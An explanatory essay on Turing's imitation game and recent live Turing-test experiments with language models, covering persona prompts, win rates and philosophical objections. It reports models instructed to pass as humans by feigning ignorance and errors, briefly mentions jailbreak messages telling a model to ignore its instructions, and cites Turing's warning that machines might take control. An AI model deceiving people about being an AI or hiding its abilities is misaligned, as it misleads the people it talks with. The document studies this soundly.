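# Alan Turing's imitation game in the era of large language models

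## What Turing proposed and what he predicted

In the Turing test, a person types questions to a hidden human and a hidden machine and tries to tell which is which. The British mathematician Alan Turing described it in 1950 as the "imitation game". Researchers have returned to it since 2023 because large language models (programs that learn to produce language from vast amounts of text, and the basis of modern chatbots) now converse well enough to make the outcome uncertain. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, found that some models can pass a three-player version like Turing's. They see two uses for the game today. Most tests of AI systems consist of fixed, narrow questions, so a model can score well by memorising answers, but a person in conversation can change the subject or press on a weak reply. The game also measures how well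 a program can deceive people about what it is.

When Turing's paper on the game appeared in the philosophy journal *Mind* in 1950, he had already worked out the theory of general-purpose computers and helped to break German naval ciphers, and he was writing programs for an early electronic computer at Manchester. Jack Copeland, introducing the paper in *The Essential Turing* (2004), quotes Turing's friend Robin Gandy, who remembered Turing reading passages aloud with a smile and sometimes a giggle. Gandy regarded the paper as "propaganda", meant to persuade philosophers and scientists that computers could behave intelligently. That may explain why the game's rules are looser than a laboratory experiment's.

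### The rules of the game

Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, begins with a party game that involves no machine. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator in another room questions them, knowing them only as X and Y, to work out which is the man. Their answers arrive typed so that the interrogator cannot judge by voice. The man tries to cause a wrong identification. Asked about the length of his hair, he might claim that the longest strands are about nine inches. The woman tries to help the interrogator, probably by telling the truth. She can add that she is the real woman and that the interrogator should ignore the other player, but this doesn't help because the man can write the same.

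Turing then puts a machine in the man's place and asks what will happen. The other player is still a woman at this point, so some commentators have concluded that the computer must impersonate a woman. Copeland thinks that unlikely. Some pages later Turing restates the question with a man as the other player, and in 1952 he described the machine's task as pretending to be a man. Jones and Bergen follow the broader reading, in which the machine tries to pass for a person of either sex.

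Turing's sample questions show the kind of conversation he had in mind. The interrogator asks for a sonnet on the Forth Bridge, and the player declines, saying they were never good at poetry. The interrogator asks the player to add 34,957 and 70,764, and the player answers 105,621 after about thirty seconds. In a chess problem, the interrogator has only a king against the player's king and rook, and the player finds checkmate in fifteen seconds.

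The answer to the sum is wrong, and the correct total is 105,721. Turing doesn't comment on the error, but it was probably deliberate. Later in the paper he considers the objection that an interrogator could identify a machine by its perfect arithmetic, and replies that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes on purpose. A good player may therefore have to hide abilities as well as display them. Refusing to write the sonnet didn't hurt the player's chances, since many people would refuse too.

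Conversation suited Turing because it lets the interrogator bring in "almost any one of the fields of human endeavour" without testing the players' physical traits. He saw little point in giving a thinking machine artificial flesh. The players may brag about their strength or charms, but the interrogator cannot demand a demonstration.

### Why Turing wanted a different question

Turing opens the paper with the question "Can machines think?" but drops it within a paragraph, because answering it would first require defining "machine" and "think". If the definitions followed ordinary usage, the answer would have to come from something like an opinion poll, which he calls absurd. He therefore substitutes a question in "relatively unambiguous words". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* similarly says that, at least in Turing's eyes, people can discuss precisely whether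 a digital computer can do well in a particular game. Turing acknowledges that opinions will differ on whether the new question is a fair substitute, and he devotes nearly half the paper to nine objections.

Writers often credit Turing with a definition of thinking. Copeland finds no support for this in the text, where Turing speaks of a "criterion", and one passage counts heavily against it. Turing considers a machine that does something worth calling thinking, but in a very different way from a person. Such a machine would stand out in conversation and lose the game. He concedes that this is a very strong objection, and answers only that it need not trouble anyone if some machine does play well. So on his own account a machine that loses might still think, though he wanted people to draw a conclusion when a machine succeeds.

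### One criterion and two forecasts

Turing's criterion for success compares two error rates. He asks whether the interrogator will "decide wrongly as often" with the machine in the game as when a man and a woman play it. If interrogators misidentify the man and the woman in 40 games out of 100, a machine needs to cause 40 errors in 100, not 50, to meet the standard. If men succeed in deceiving interrogators only 20 times, 20 is enough. The party game therefore sets the baseline for scoring the machine, as Copeland stresses against Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges, who had called it a red herring.

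The figures that people usually attach to the Turing test come from a forecast, one of several beliefs Turing states before he turns to the objections. He expects that in about fifty years, computers with a storage capacity of about 10⁹ will play so well that "an average interrogator" will have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes of questioning. At least 30 per cent of verdicts would then be wrong. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, so interrogators could still do a good deal better than chance under this forecast.

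Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *Who are you?*, note that the five minutes and the 70 per cent are part of Turing's prediction, not his criterion. Organisers of public contests have treated them as part of the criterion. *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) recounts a 2014 event at the Royal Society whose organisers announced that a chatbot had passed. They had set five-minute conversations and a pass mark of 30 per cent of the judges, and said they had followed Turing's design carefully. The mistake is somewhat understandable, since the forecast is the only place in his paper where Turing puts numbers on good play. But he offers them as a guess about the state of computing around the year 2000, and never writes that a machine that reaches them thinks.

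Turing's storage figure of 10⁹ is in binary digits, or bits, and equals about 125 megabytes. *Variations of the Turing Test in the Age of Internet* (2009) rounds this to 128 megabytes, a common memory size in home computers around the turn of the century. The Manchester computer of 1950 held about 165,000 bits, so Turing was asking for some six thousand times as much. He thought engineers would manage this but that programming would be harder. He estimated that about sixty people, each writing a thousand digits of program a day as he did, might finish the job in fifty years of steady work if they threw nothing away. (At that rate they would produce about 1.1 billion digits.) He wanted a faster method, so he proposed writing a simple program that resembled a child's mind and then educating it.

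In the same passage, Turing also predicts how people will talk. He calls the original question, whether machines can think, "too meaningless to deserve discussion", but he believes that by the end of the century usage and educated opinion will have changed so much that one can "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". This prediction could be tested with an opinion poll, which Turing rejected as a way of finding out whether machines think, but not with scores in the imitation game.

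### The radio talks

Turing took part in two BBC programmes that help in interpreting the paper. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk from around 1951, he warned that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another, so that at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". This warning does not depend on the imitation game, since his reasoning does not require a machine to pass for a person.

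The test came up in January 1952, in a discussion called *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* (1952). The other speakers were the mathematician Max Newman, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, who chaired it. Turing declined to define thinking, and suggested calling machines that pass "Grade A" to avoid prejudging whether they think. He also changed the rules by replacing the lone interrogator with a jury. The jury has to judge "quite a number of times", sometimes with a real man at the other end, and the machine must fool a "considerable proportion" of the jury.

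He was also much more cautious about dates. When Newman asked about a contest with "no questions barred", Turing replied that a machine would need "at least 100 years" to stand any chance, which means no earlier than 2052. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot cites this reply in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* to reject the common belief that Turing expected a machine to pass around the year 2000.

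Proudfoot is right that in 1950 Turing did not forecast a pass by his own criterion. It is harder to tell whether the two dates are consistent. Free questioning cannot fully explain the difference, because the 1950 paper does not limit the subjects either. The earlier date was for five minutes of questioning by an average interrogator, with an error rate of 30 per cent, and Turing may have imagined a longer and tougher examination when Newman asked him. He may also have grown more careful. A BBC producer who met him in 1950 suspected that an unfavourable reaction to the *Mind* article had made him "excessively cautious". We cannot tell from the surviving words which explanation is right, and anyone who checks Turing's record as a forecaster has to state which of the two forecasts they mean.

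### What he left open

Turing leaves several decisions to anyone who wants to run the game. In 1950 the interrogator is "average", and in 1952 the jurors "should not be expert about machines". *Passed the Turing Test* (2024) connects the choice of laypeople with Turing's wish to tease critics who felt sure of human superiority, since an ordinary person who cannot pick out the machine makes the point well. Turing does not specify how much practice the interrogators should have or whether they may learn which questions work. He gives a conversation length only in the forecast, and he gives no number of games. The human player should help the interrogator, but Turing does not say how hard that person must try. The 1950 criterion for passing depends on a man-woman game that somebody would have to run first, and "a considerable proportion" could mean almost any share.

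Some scholars infer from this looseness that Turing never meant the game chiefly as an experiment. *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment* (2024) counts a series of variants in the 1950 paper and finds the five-minute version the least vague. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) treats the variants as a sign that the game is there to illustrate a larger argument about what digital computers can do. This reading fits the way Turing keeps returning to the game when he answers objections, but it fits less well with his remark that the only really satisfactory support for his views would come from waiting until the end of the century "and then doing the experiment described". He seems to have wanted the game to support his argument in 1950 and to be carried out as a real trial later.

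Modern experimenters have filled the gaps with two main forms of the test. They call each hidden party a witness, a word Turing used. In a two-party test, the interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is a human or a machine. In a three-party test, the interrogator talks to one of each at the same time and picks the human. The three-party form is closer to the 1950 game, but the two-party form also has some basis in Turing's own remarks. He compared the game "with the player B omitted" to an oral examination, and the jury in his 1952 version, which only sometimes questions a real man, appears to question one witness at a time.

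Jones and Bergen expect the three-party test to be harder for a machine because the interrogator can compare its answers with a real person's, rather than with a general idea of how people write. The three-party test also removes a source of error. In a two-party test, which has only one witness, a trusting interrogator may call every witness human, giving the machine a perfect score whatever its skill. In a three-party test, the same interrogator knows that exactly one of the witnesses is a machine and must choose which.

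The usual measure in a three-party test is the machine's win rate, the share of games in which the interrogator picks the machine as the human. The interrogator is right in the remaining games, so the 70 per cent in Turing's forecast corresponds to a win rate of 30 per cent. An interrogator who guesses will pick the machine half the time. In the recent three-party studies, a machine therefore passes if its win rate is not significantly below 50 per cent, meaning there is no good statistical evidence that the interrogators did better than guessing. This standard is simpler than Turing's because it needs no man-woman game, but inattentive interrogators would let any machine pass. Jones and Bergen guard against this by including ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, to check that interrogators are paying enough attention to spot it.

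A model's result also depends on its instructions. Jones and Bergen gave some models little more than the goal of convincing the interrogator that they were human, along with facts about the study and recent news. Others also received a persona prompt, which told them to play someone young and introverted who knows internet culture and uses slang. Turing had allowed for this kind of pretence. When he was asked in the 1952 discussion whether the machine might lie, he answered that it was "permitted all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like", IEEE Spectrum reports.

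## Experiments with live conversation

### Two-party tests

The Israeli company AI21 Labs ran the first very large test of this kind with language models in 2023, as an online game. Jannai, Meron and colleagues report in *Human or Not?* (2023) that more than 1.5 million people played the game in its first month. Each player chatted for two minutes with a partner who was either another player or a bot, and then guessed which. Players guessed correctly in 68 per cent of all games, 73 per cent when the partner was human and 60 per cent when it was a bot.

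The rules helped the bots by keeping chats short. Players had twenty seconds to write each message and no more than 100 characters, so a typical chat contained four or five messages from each side. Every bot had a character with a name, a job and a home town, and AI21 supplied some of them with local news and weather. Many players took typing errors as a sign of a human, but AI21 had instructed some bots to make them. In chats where someone commented on spelling, players recognised the bot only 54.7 per cent of the time. When players asked about geopolitical conflicts, they recognised it 68 per cent of the time. The game had no weak chatbot for comparison, so we can't tell how many of the wrong guesses came from careless players.

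Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists at the University of California San Diego, tried to fix these problems in *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023). They allowed up to five minutes per game, gave the interrogator and the witness separate roles, and added ELIZA. They analysed 4,730 games with volunteers from social media. The results for OpenAI's GPT-4 depended heavily on its instructions. With the worst prompt it convinced 6 per cent of interrogators that it was human, though in only 18 games, and with the best it convinced 49.7 per cent in 855 games. Real people convinced 66 per cent and ELIZA 22 per cent.

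The best prompt described a young, sassy person who typed mostly in lower case, misspelled words, was bad at maths and didn't much care about convincing anyone. Jones and Bergen also gave GPT-4 one of AI21's prompts. With it, the model convinced only 21 per cent of interrogators, about as many as ELIZA. AI21's bots had done almost twice as well in the two-minute game, which suggests that the hurried format explains much of their success.

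For their next experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) recruited 500 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Each person played once. With a lightly revised version of the best earlier prompt, GPT-4 convinced 54 per cent of its interrogators that it was human, GPT-3.5 convinced 50 per cent and ELIZA again convinced 22 per cent. Jones and Bergen counted GPT-4's result as a pass because it did not differ significantly from 50 per cent. But real people convinced 67 per cent, significantly more than GPT-4.

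In a two-party test, the interrogator never has to choose between a human and a machine, so a score of 50 per cent does not show parity with humans. Giunti (2025), in *ChatGPT-4 in the Turing Test*, accepts both forms of the test as valid but argues that the 50 per cent mark suits only the three-party form. GPT-4 fell short of the stricter standard, the score of real people, in both experiments. The newer GPT-4o met that standard when Jones, Rathi and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with students in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, an expanded version of the 2024 paper. GPT-4o convinced 77 per cent of interrogators that it was human, while real people convinced 71 per cent.

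GPT-3.5's scores differed widely between experiments, which is a reason not to rely too heavily on any single figure. In 2023 it convinced only 14 per cent of interrogators, but it later convinced 50 per cent with nearly the same prompt. The earlier figure comes from only 28 games, and the later experiment used a newer version of the model and paid participants. ELIZA's score didn't change, so the second group was probably not just more gullible.

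### The three-party experiments

Jones and Bergen then tested the three-party form. They released a first version of the results in March 2025 and published the full paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in May 2026. The participants were 126 psychology students at their university (average age 21) and 158 Prolific workers (average age 39). Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness.

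The interrogator saw a split screen with one conversation on each side, and wrote the first message in both. Neither witness could see the other's conversation. Messages could contain up to 300 characters, and the software delayed the machine's replies according to their length so that fast replies would not identify it. After five minutes at most, the interrogator judged which witness was human, gave a confidence level and explained the choice. The 1,023 games had a median length of eight messages and 4.2 minutes.

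Jones and Bergen tested OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, each with the persona prompt and with a shorter prompt that left out the persona. Both prompts included facts that real participants would know, such as the pay for the Prolific workers or the current psychology courses for the students. Jones and Bergen had chosen the persona prompt and these two models after an exploratory round with five prompts and seven models. The baselines were ELIZA and GPT-4o without a persona.

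| Machine witness | Win rate, students | Win rate, online workers | Win rate, both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no persona | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 17% | 25% | 21% |

The persona doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, so that interrogators chose the model over the real person in nearly three games out of four. Both models passed in both groups when given the persona, but GPT-4.5 without it did not do significantly better in either group than ELIZA, a program sixty years older.

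Every machine in the table fooled the students less often than it fooled the online workers. Jones and Bergen suggest that students could draw on common ground with each other, such as the latest slang or where to have lunch on campus. Even so, most students picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human over a fellow student.

### What guessing would look like

GPT-4.5 with the persona won 111 of 147 games among the online workers and 74 of 107 among the students, or 185 of 254 in total. If every interrogator had tossed a coin, we would expect 127 wins, with a standard deviation of about 8 (the square root of 254 × ½ × ½). Guessing would therefore produce between about 111 and 143 wins 19 times out of 20. The actual total is 58 above the expected number, more than seven standard deviations, and guessing would reach it less than once in a trillion attempts. Each interrogator met this version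 of GPT-4.5 at most once, so a few gullible people can't have produced the result by playing it repeatedly.

A win rate near 50 per cent is harder to interpret, because students clicking at random could also produce it. LLaMa with the persona won 49 of its 108 games against students, while random guessing would give an average of 54, with a standard deviation of about 5. But the same group picked ELIZA as the human in only 11 of 60 games, when guessing would give about 30, so on the whole they must have been paying attention.

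Including ELIZA does not make up for a shortage of games, however. Wellyanto and colleagues ran a three-party test in which a system had to imitate a member of the research team, using ten years of his messages. His friends and colleagues picked the real man in 13 of 20 rounds, giving the system a win rate of 35 per cent. This is not significantly below 50 per cent, but only because there were so few rounds, and Wellyanto and colleagues treat the result as only suggestive. GPT-4.5 without the persona had almost the same win rate, 36 per cent, which over 141 games is more than three standard deviations below chance. The standard of "not significantly below 50 per cent" is flawed because it is easier to meet in a small study. GPT-4.5's score with the persona is so far above 50 per cent that this flaw does not affect it.

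### Fifteen minutes instead of five

Five minutes may be too little time to identify a machine, so Jones and Bergen ran a third experiment with 205 Prolific workers and 396 games. Every game lasted fifteen minutes, and the median conversation grew from 8 messages to 22. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 replaced it, with the same persona. GPT-5 won 59 per cent of its games, LLaMa 56 per cent and ELIZA 17 per cent.

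Both language models passed again. GPT-5's lead over the human witnesses was only marginally significant, though, and because it is a different model from GPT-4.5, its score can't be used to measure how the extra ten minutes affected GPT-4.5. The comparison is fairer for LLaMa, whose win rate among Prolific workers fell from 65 per cent in the short games to 56 per cent in the long ones. This fall could easily be chance, but in the five-minute experiments interrogators had also done better against LLaMa in games that lasted longer. Extra time may help interrogators a little, but in the long games they still did not pick out the human more often than they would have by guessing.

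### What interrogators asked

Turing's sample questions were about poetry, arithmetic and chess, but modern interrogators mostly made small talk. In the five-minute three-party games, 61 per cent of conversations included questions about the witness's day, job or other personal details, and 50 per cent touched on opinions, feelings, humour or experiences. Interrogators tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent of games. In explaining their verdicts, they most often mentioned style, such as a typing error, or the flow of the conversation, and some wrote that they could "just tell".

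The most accurate interrogators typed nonsense or used a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model drop its instructions, such as telling it to ignore everything it had read before. Few people tried either, and Jones and Bergen caution that those who did may simply have been skilful interrogators who would have done well with other questions too. Asking about the weather or about human experiences was among the least effective approaches. A model can draw on its training text to answer such questions, because that text is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind.

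Questions about human experience had looked much more promising in the 2024 two-party experiment. Jones and Bergen found that interrogators who asked them were right 75 per cent of the time, and those who asked about logic or maths were right 78 per cent of the time. Both the models and the format changed between the experiments, so we can't give a single reason why these questions stopped working. Still, it would be unwise to teach people a fixed list of good questions.

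In the three-party games, verdicts were among the most accurate when interrogators judged a witness to be human because it lacked knowledge. Interrogators remarked that any AI should have known the answer. Turing had expected a machine to hide its skill at arithmetic, but a language model also has to hide much of its general knowledge. ELIZA won some games because interrogators found it sarcastic or rude and expected an AI to be more polite.

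Knowing about AI did not help much. In the 2023 experiment, people who said they knew more about language models were more accurate, and accuracy also rose with the number of games played. The 2024 experiment found no benefit from such knowledge, and neither did the three-party experiments, whether the games lasted five minutes or fifteen. Frequent use of chatbots made no consistent difference either. Participants had picked up this knowledge and experience on their own. Those in the three-party games never learned whether their verdicts were right, so those games did not test whether practice with feedback would improve accuracy.

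### Two studies in which the models failed

Interrogators usually identified the machine in two earlier three-party studies. Temtsin, Proudfoot and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4-Turbo under rules close to Turing's text. They set no time limit and also ran a game in which a man imitated a woman, the baseline that Turing's criterion calls for. All but one participant identified the machine. Restrepo Echavarría (2025) ran ten tests of ChatGPT-4 with different interrogators and human players, and the interrogators were right in nine.

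Giunti disputes the conclusion that ChatGPT-4 fails the Turing test, partly because the data are so limited. Guessing would produce nine or more correct verdicts in only about one of every 93 sets of ten games, so the interrogators could probably tell ChatGPT-4 from a human. Their true accuracy is much less certain, since anything from about 56 per cent to nearly 100 per cent would fit the result.

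This leaves less conflict with the later experiments than the headlines suggest. GPT-4o without a persona won 21 per cent of its games in Jones and Bergen's study, so interrogators were right 79 per cent of the time. Interrogators with that accuracy would get at least nine out of ten right in about a third of ten-game studies. Restrepo Echavarría's result is therefore roughly what we would expect from Jones and Bergen's figures for a model of that generation without a good persona.

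The interrogators told Restrepo Echavarría that they recognised the machine because it answered more intelligently than the human. The prompts that Jones and Bergen had developed since 2023 addressed this problem by describing a casual young person with limited knowledge and careless spelling.

Session length is a weaker explanation. According to Giunti, interrogators in Restrepo Echavarría's tests talked to the two players one after the other on WhatsApp, in seven-minute sessions. These were hardly longer than Jones and Bergen's first games, and comparing the witnesses should have been harder in separate chats than on a split screen. Yet the interrogators succeeded in seven minutes against ChatGPT-4, while fifteen minutes were not enough against GPT-5 or LLaMa with the persona. The unlimited time in the study by Temtsin and colleagues may still have mattered. Jones and Bergen think that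 tests of an hour or more might be more demanding.

The participants' motivation may have differed too. Jones and Bergen paid the online workers and gave the students course credit, but they offered no reward for a correct verdict, and they suggest that higher stakes might make interrogators more discerning. They also concede that the human witnesses might have matched GPT-4.5 if they too had been told to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

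Newer models and better prompts together most likely explain the gap. These experiments can't show how much each contributed, because none of them tested GPT-4-Turbo with the persona prompt in a three-party game or gave interrogators unlimited time with GPT-4.5.

### Who deserves the credit

GPT-4.5 won 73 per cent of its games with one set of instructions and 36 per cent with another, so perhaps the credit for passing belongs to the people who wrote the better instructions. Jones and Bergen reply that every AI system needs some kind of programming, and that ELIZA's behaviour also comes from rules that a person wrote. Without a prompt, a language model would fail for a trivial reason, by admitting that it is an AI. They add that developers could train a model to behave the same way without a written persona, and that this would hardly change the conclusion.

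The reply is convincing, but only up to a point. A persona prompt can specify a character and a style, but not answers to questions that an interrogator has not yet thought of. The model has to supply those throughout a five- or fifteen-minute conversation. The choice of model also matters, since GPT-4.5 did 17 percentage points better than LLaMa with the same persona.

But the objection is right that the result depends on both the model and the prompt. The shorter prompt included the goal and plenty of background, yet the models still did not find a way to seem human on their own. Jones and Bergen accept that this is significant and acknowledge that they don't know how much the results depend on the particular wording of their prompt. This offers little reassurance to someone worried about impersonation, because a page of instructions is easy to write and copy.

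### Models newer than GPT-5

No clear case has emerged of a live Turing test with a model newer than GPT-5. *Human or Not?* is still by far the largest experiment, but its models date from 2023. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) describes group discussions among 17 people and 19 language models, in which each participant judged the others. Models still sometimes passed for humans, but they weren't compared with a single human rival, so the results can't be converted into a win rate. The study by Wellyanto and colleagues, in which a model imitated one person, appeared in November 2026 but used Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model from 2024.

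Experiments with live participants take time to run and publish, and companies withdraw their models quickly. OpenAI retired GPT-4.5 before Jones and Bergen could include it in the fifteen-minute games, and Wellyanto and colleagues can no longer rerun their system. LLaMa-3.1-405B is easier to test again because Meta released its weights for download.

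## What a pass shows, and how Turing's forecasts fared

### Turing's case for judging by conversation

Turing took success in the game seriously mainly because people credit one another with minds without direct proof. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in a 1949 lecture that a machine would not equal a brain until it could write a sonnet "because of thoughts and emotions felt". Turing answered that nobody can observe such feelings in another person either. If we demanded direct proof of them, each of us could be sure only of our own mind, a position called solipsism. In practice, people follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expected most supporters of Jefferson's argument to accept the game rather than become solipsists.

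Turing imagined a searching conversation. In his example, an examiner questions a machine about its sonnet, which begins by comparing someone to a summer's day. The machine explains that "a spring day" wouldn't scan, and that "a winter's day" would, but nobody wants to be compared to one. When the examiner objects that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine replies that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing thought answers like these would show that the machine had not merely learned its lines "parrot fashion". Most modern interrogators make small talk and rarely press a witness this way, so GPT-4.5's pass is weaker evidence of thought than a pass in Turing's imagined examination would be.

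His argument also leaves out some of the evidence we have about other people. They have brains like ours and learned to talk in much the same way, so we can reasonably suppose that their words come from thoughts like ours. A language model learned from an enormous amount of human writing, which is another possible explanation of why it sounds like a person who thinks. Humanlike conversation is therefore weaker evidence of thought in a language model than in a stranger on the telephone, though this doesn't prove that the model has no thoughts.

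### The classic objections

The philosopher Keith Gunderson parodied the game in 1964. In his version, the interrogator puts a foot through a hole in a wall and has to say whether a man or a woman stepped on it. A box that drops rocks might do as well as the man, but nobody would conclude that rocks can imitate people. The AI researchers Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford complained in 1995 that the result depends on the judge's skill, and that a pass is a failure to find a difference, which can also happen because the judge is careless.

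Careless guessing cannot explain GPT-4.5's 73 per cent. A general weakness for chatty programs cannot explain it either, because the same people usually recognised ELIZA. Jones and Bergen do see partial support for the objection in ELIZA's 23 per cent, which was as good as GPT-4o's score without a persona. None of these figures refutes Gunderson's deeper point that the same effect can have very different causes.

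The philosopher Ned Block developed that point in 1981. A typed conversation of limited length can go in only finitely many ways, so in principle a programmer could store sensible replies for all of them. The machine would pass by looking up each answer, but Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster.

Nobody could build this machine. In the fifteen-minute games, interrogators sent about 11 messages to each witness. If they had a million sensible messages to choose from at each turn, surely too low a figure when messages can run to 300 characters, there would be 10⁶⁶ different sequences, and the Earth contains only about 10⁵⁰ atoms. LLaMa's stored numbers take up less than 10¹³ bits, so it must produce most of its replies without looking them up. Block knew that his machine was impractical and wanted only to show that intelligence depends on how a system produces its answers.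 If he is right, we can't define thinking as the ability to pass, but a pass can still be evidence of thinking, because the simplest way of faking one is physically impossible.

Robert French, a cognitive scientist, argued in 1990 that the test is too hard because only something that had experienced the world as humans do could pass, which would exclude any intelligence with a different history. The live experiments seem to refute him. GPT-4.5 and LLaMa passed without such experience, and questions about human experience were among the least effective that interrogators asked.

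But French proposed subtler questions. His interrogator would ask witnesses to rate, for example, "Flugblogs" as a name for a breakfast cereal, and would compare their ratings with those of a sample of people questioned beforehand. People answer such questions from half-conscious associations that French thought a machine could not acquire without living a human life. Because people disagree, a single rating proves little, and the method requires many questions and some statistics. Jones and Bergen didn't train anyone to use it, and a typical five-minute conversation left room for about four questions to each witness. Their results are evidence against the idea that a lack of experience will show up in ordinary conversation, but they do not test French's method. Human writing may also record many of these associations indirectly, so a model could learn them without a body.

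### How a machine can seem more human than a person

Jones and Bergen suggest that the game now measures humanlikeness more than intelligence. An interrogator can't directly see which witness is human, and can only compare each one with their own ideas of how people and AIs write. A machine can beat a real person by writing more like the interrogator's idea of a person, or less like their idea of an AI. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Benjamin Bergen says that the models won by making mistakes as a human would, and that he doesn't think this is the kind of intelligence Turing had in mind.

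On this account, a machine can win more than half its games because people differ in how human they seem. If two real people competed as witnesses, the wittier or more relaxed one might usually win. Someone who seemed more human than about three-quarters of the other participants would win about as often as GPT-4.5 did.

A win rate of 73 per cent is hard to reconcile with the claim that interrogators couldn't tell the difference, because an interrogator who reversed every verdict would have been right 73 per cent of the time. Overall, people were detecting a real difference between GPT-4.5 and the human witnesses but drawing the wrong conclusion from it. LLaMa, at 56 per cent, was closer to being strictly indistinguishable. Jones and Bergen acknowledge that a score far from 50 per cent in either direction could count as a failure of indistinguishability, though they prefer to compare the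 model with an unusually convincing person.

They also argue that superficial tricks can make a machine fail but can't make it win on their own, because it must seem more human than an actual person in the same game. This claim is too strong, since many interrogators said they had decided on style, and a machine with the right slang might beat a student who types in careful sentences. The comparison with a real person rules out a machine that is merely plausible, but interrogators can still judge by superficial traits.

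If Jones and Bergen are right about what the game measures, a model that passes now could fail later. As people learn how chatbots imitate a casual young person, they may start to suspect lower-case letters and slang, and a prompt that worked in 2025 could make a model easier to identify.

### Is the test obsolete?

The best argument for retiring the test as a measure of intelligence is that a more capable machine may have to hide more of its ability to win. GPT-4.5 without a persona did not do significantly better in the game than ELIZA, although it could do far more. A score that can stay flat or fall as ability rises is a poor measure of progress. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, said in the 2024 Communications of the ACM article *Beyond Turing* that a good test needs an exact goal, whereas this one is "about deceiving people into believing they're talking to a human".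 In the same article, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that people had taken the test "too literally", and that Turing meant it as a way to think about what machine intelligence might look like.

AI researchers may already have reached a similar conclusion. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, notes that nearly every AI textbook discusses the test, but that reports of a program passing it have had relatively little effect.

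Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, proposed a replacement for Turing's test in 2023. According to Fortune (2023), an AI would receive $100,000 and have to turn it into $1 million by inventing a product, finding manufacturers and selling the goods online. Information Age reports that Suleyman wanted to know whether a machine could have "a meaningful impact in the world", rather than whether it was intelligent as such. His test has a clear result and requires long-term planning, and a machine can't pass it by making small talk. But luck and the state of the market would affect the outcome, and most people would fail, so a failure would be weak evidence that a machine had not reached human level.

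Others reject the comparison with humans altogether. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a Cambridge centre for AI research, summarises an article in *Science* by José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues. They would ask whether a system's particular strengths and weaknesses suit its role, whether working with it empowers people or erodes their skills, and whether its use benefits society as a whole. These questions are better than the imitation game for deciding whether to adopt a system, but they can't replace it for finding out whether a machine can pass for a person.

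By contrast, Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Rigorous Turing Test* that it is too early to drop a test that researchers have hardly ever run properly. GPT-4-Turbo fooled the interrogator in only one of their 37 games, while the men who imitated women succeeded in 21 of 37. They also see practical uses for a reliable test of human-level AI, since Microsoft and OpenAI have disagreed about the meaning of "artificial general intelligence" in a $13 billion contract.

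Temtsin and colleagues suspect that short time limits produced the earlier passes. Their interrogators took 14 minutes on average to identify the computer, and hardly any decided within five. But interrogators were not significantly more accurate in longer games. This doesn't rule out an effect of time limits, because interrogators chose when to stop and may have spent longest on the hardest cases. The prompt is at least as likely a reason that GPT-4-Turbo failed. It required formal answers of at most two sentences, with few questions in return, almost the opposite of the slangy persona that worked for Jones and Bergen.

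Their man-woman games also provide a measured baseline for Turing's criterion, in place of the 50 per cent that experimenters have mostly used until now. The men succeeded in 57 per cent of games, though with so few games the true rate could lie between about 41 and 72 per cent. GPT-4.5's 73 per cent is just above that range, while LLaMa's 56 per cent is about equal to the men's score. The two studies used different participants and time limits, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no reason to think that Turing's original criterion would have been harder for these models than the modern one.

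A third group treats conversation as only the first step in a larger argument. In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen (not the Bergen of the live experiments) and David Danks argue that artificial general intelligence already exists. According to a summary by Erika Johnson of the University of California, they rank the evidence in three tiers. The lowest, "Turing-test level", requires adequate conversation. The next requires olympiad gold medals and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the highest requires revolutionary discoveries. They say leading models have reached the first two, and few humans reach the third. Like Turing, they want to judge machines by the kind of evidence we accept for people, and they conclude that "insofar as individual humans possess general intelligence, current LLMs do too".

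The argument here depends almost entirely on the second tier. Failing to pass as a 19-year-old would not make a model that solves olympiad problems less intelligent, and passing would do little to convince Chen and his co-authors if the model could solve nothing. The test is therefore nearly obsolete as a measure of intelligence. It is still the most direct way to test whether a machine can impersonate someone in conversation, and Temtsin and colleagues are right that it should follow strict rules when used for that purpose.

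### The Kurzweil-Kapor bet

One well-known bet will use a much longer test. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. The Long Now Foundation administers the bet, and the proceeds go to charity (Kurzweil, 2002, *A wager on the Turing test*). The stake is $20,000 (*How hard should the Turing test be?*, 2014).

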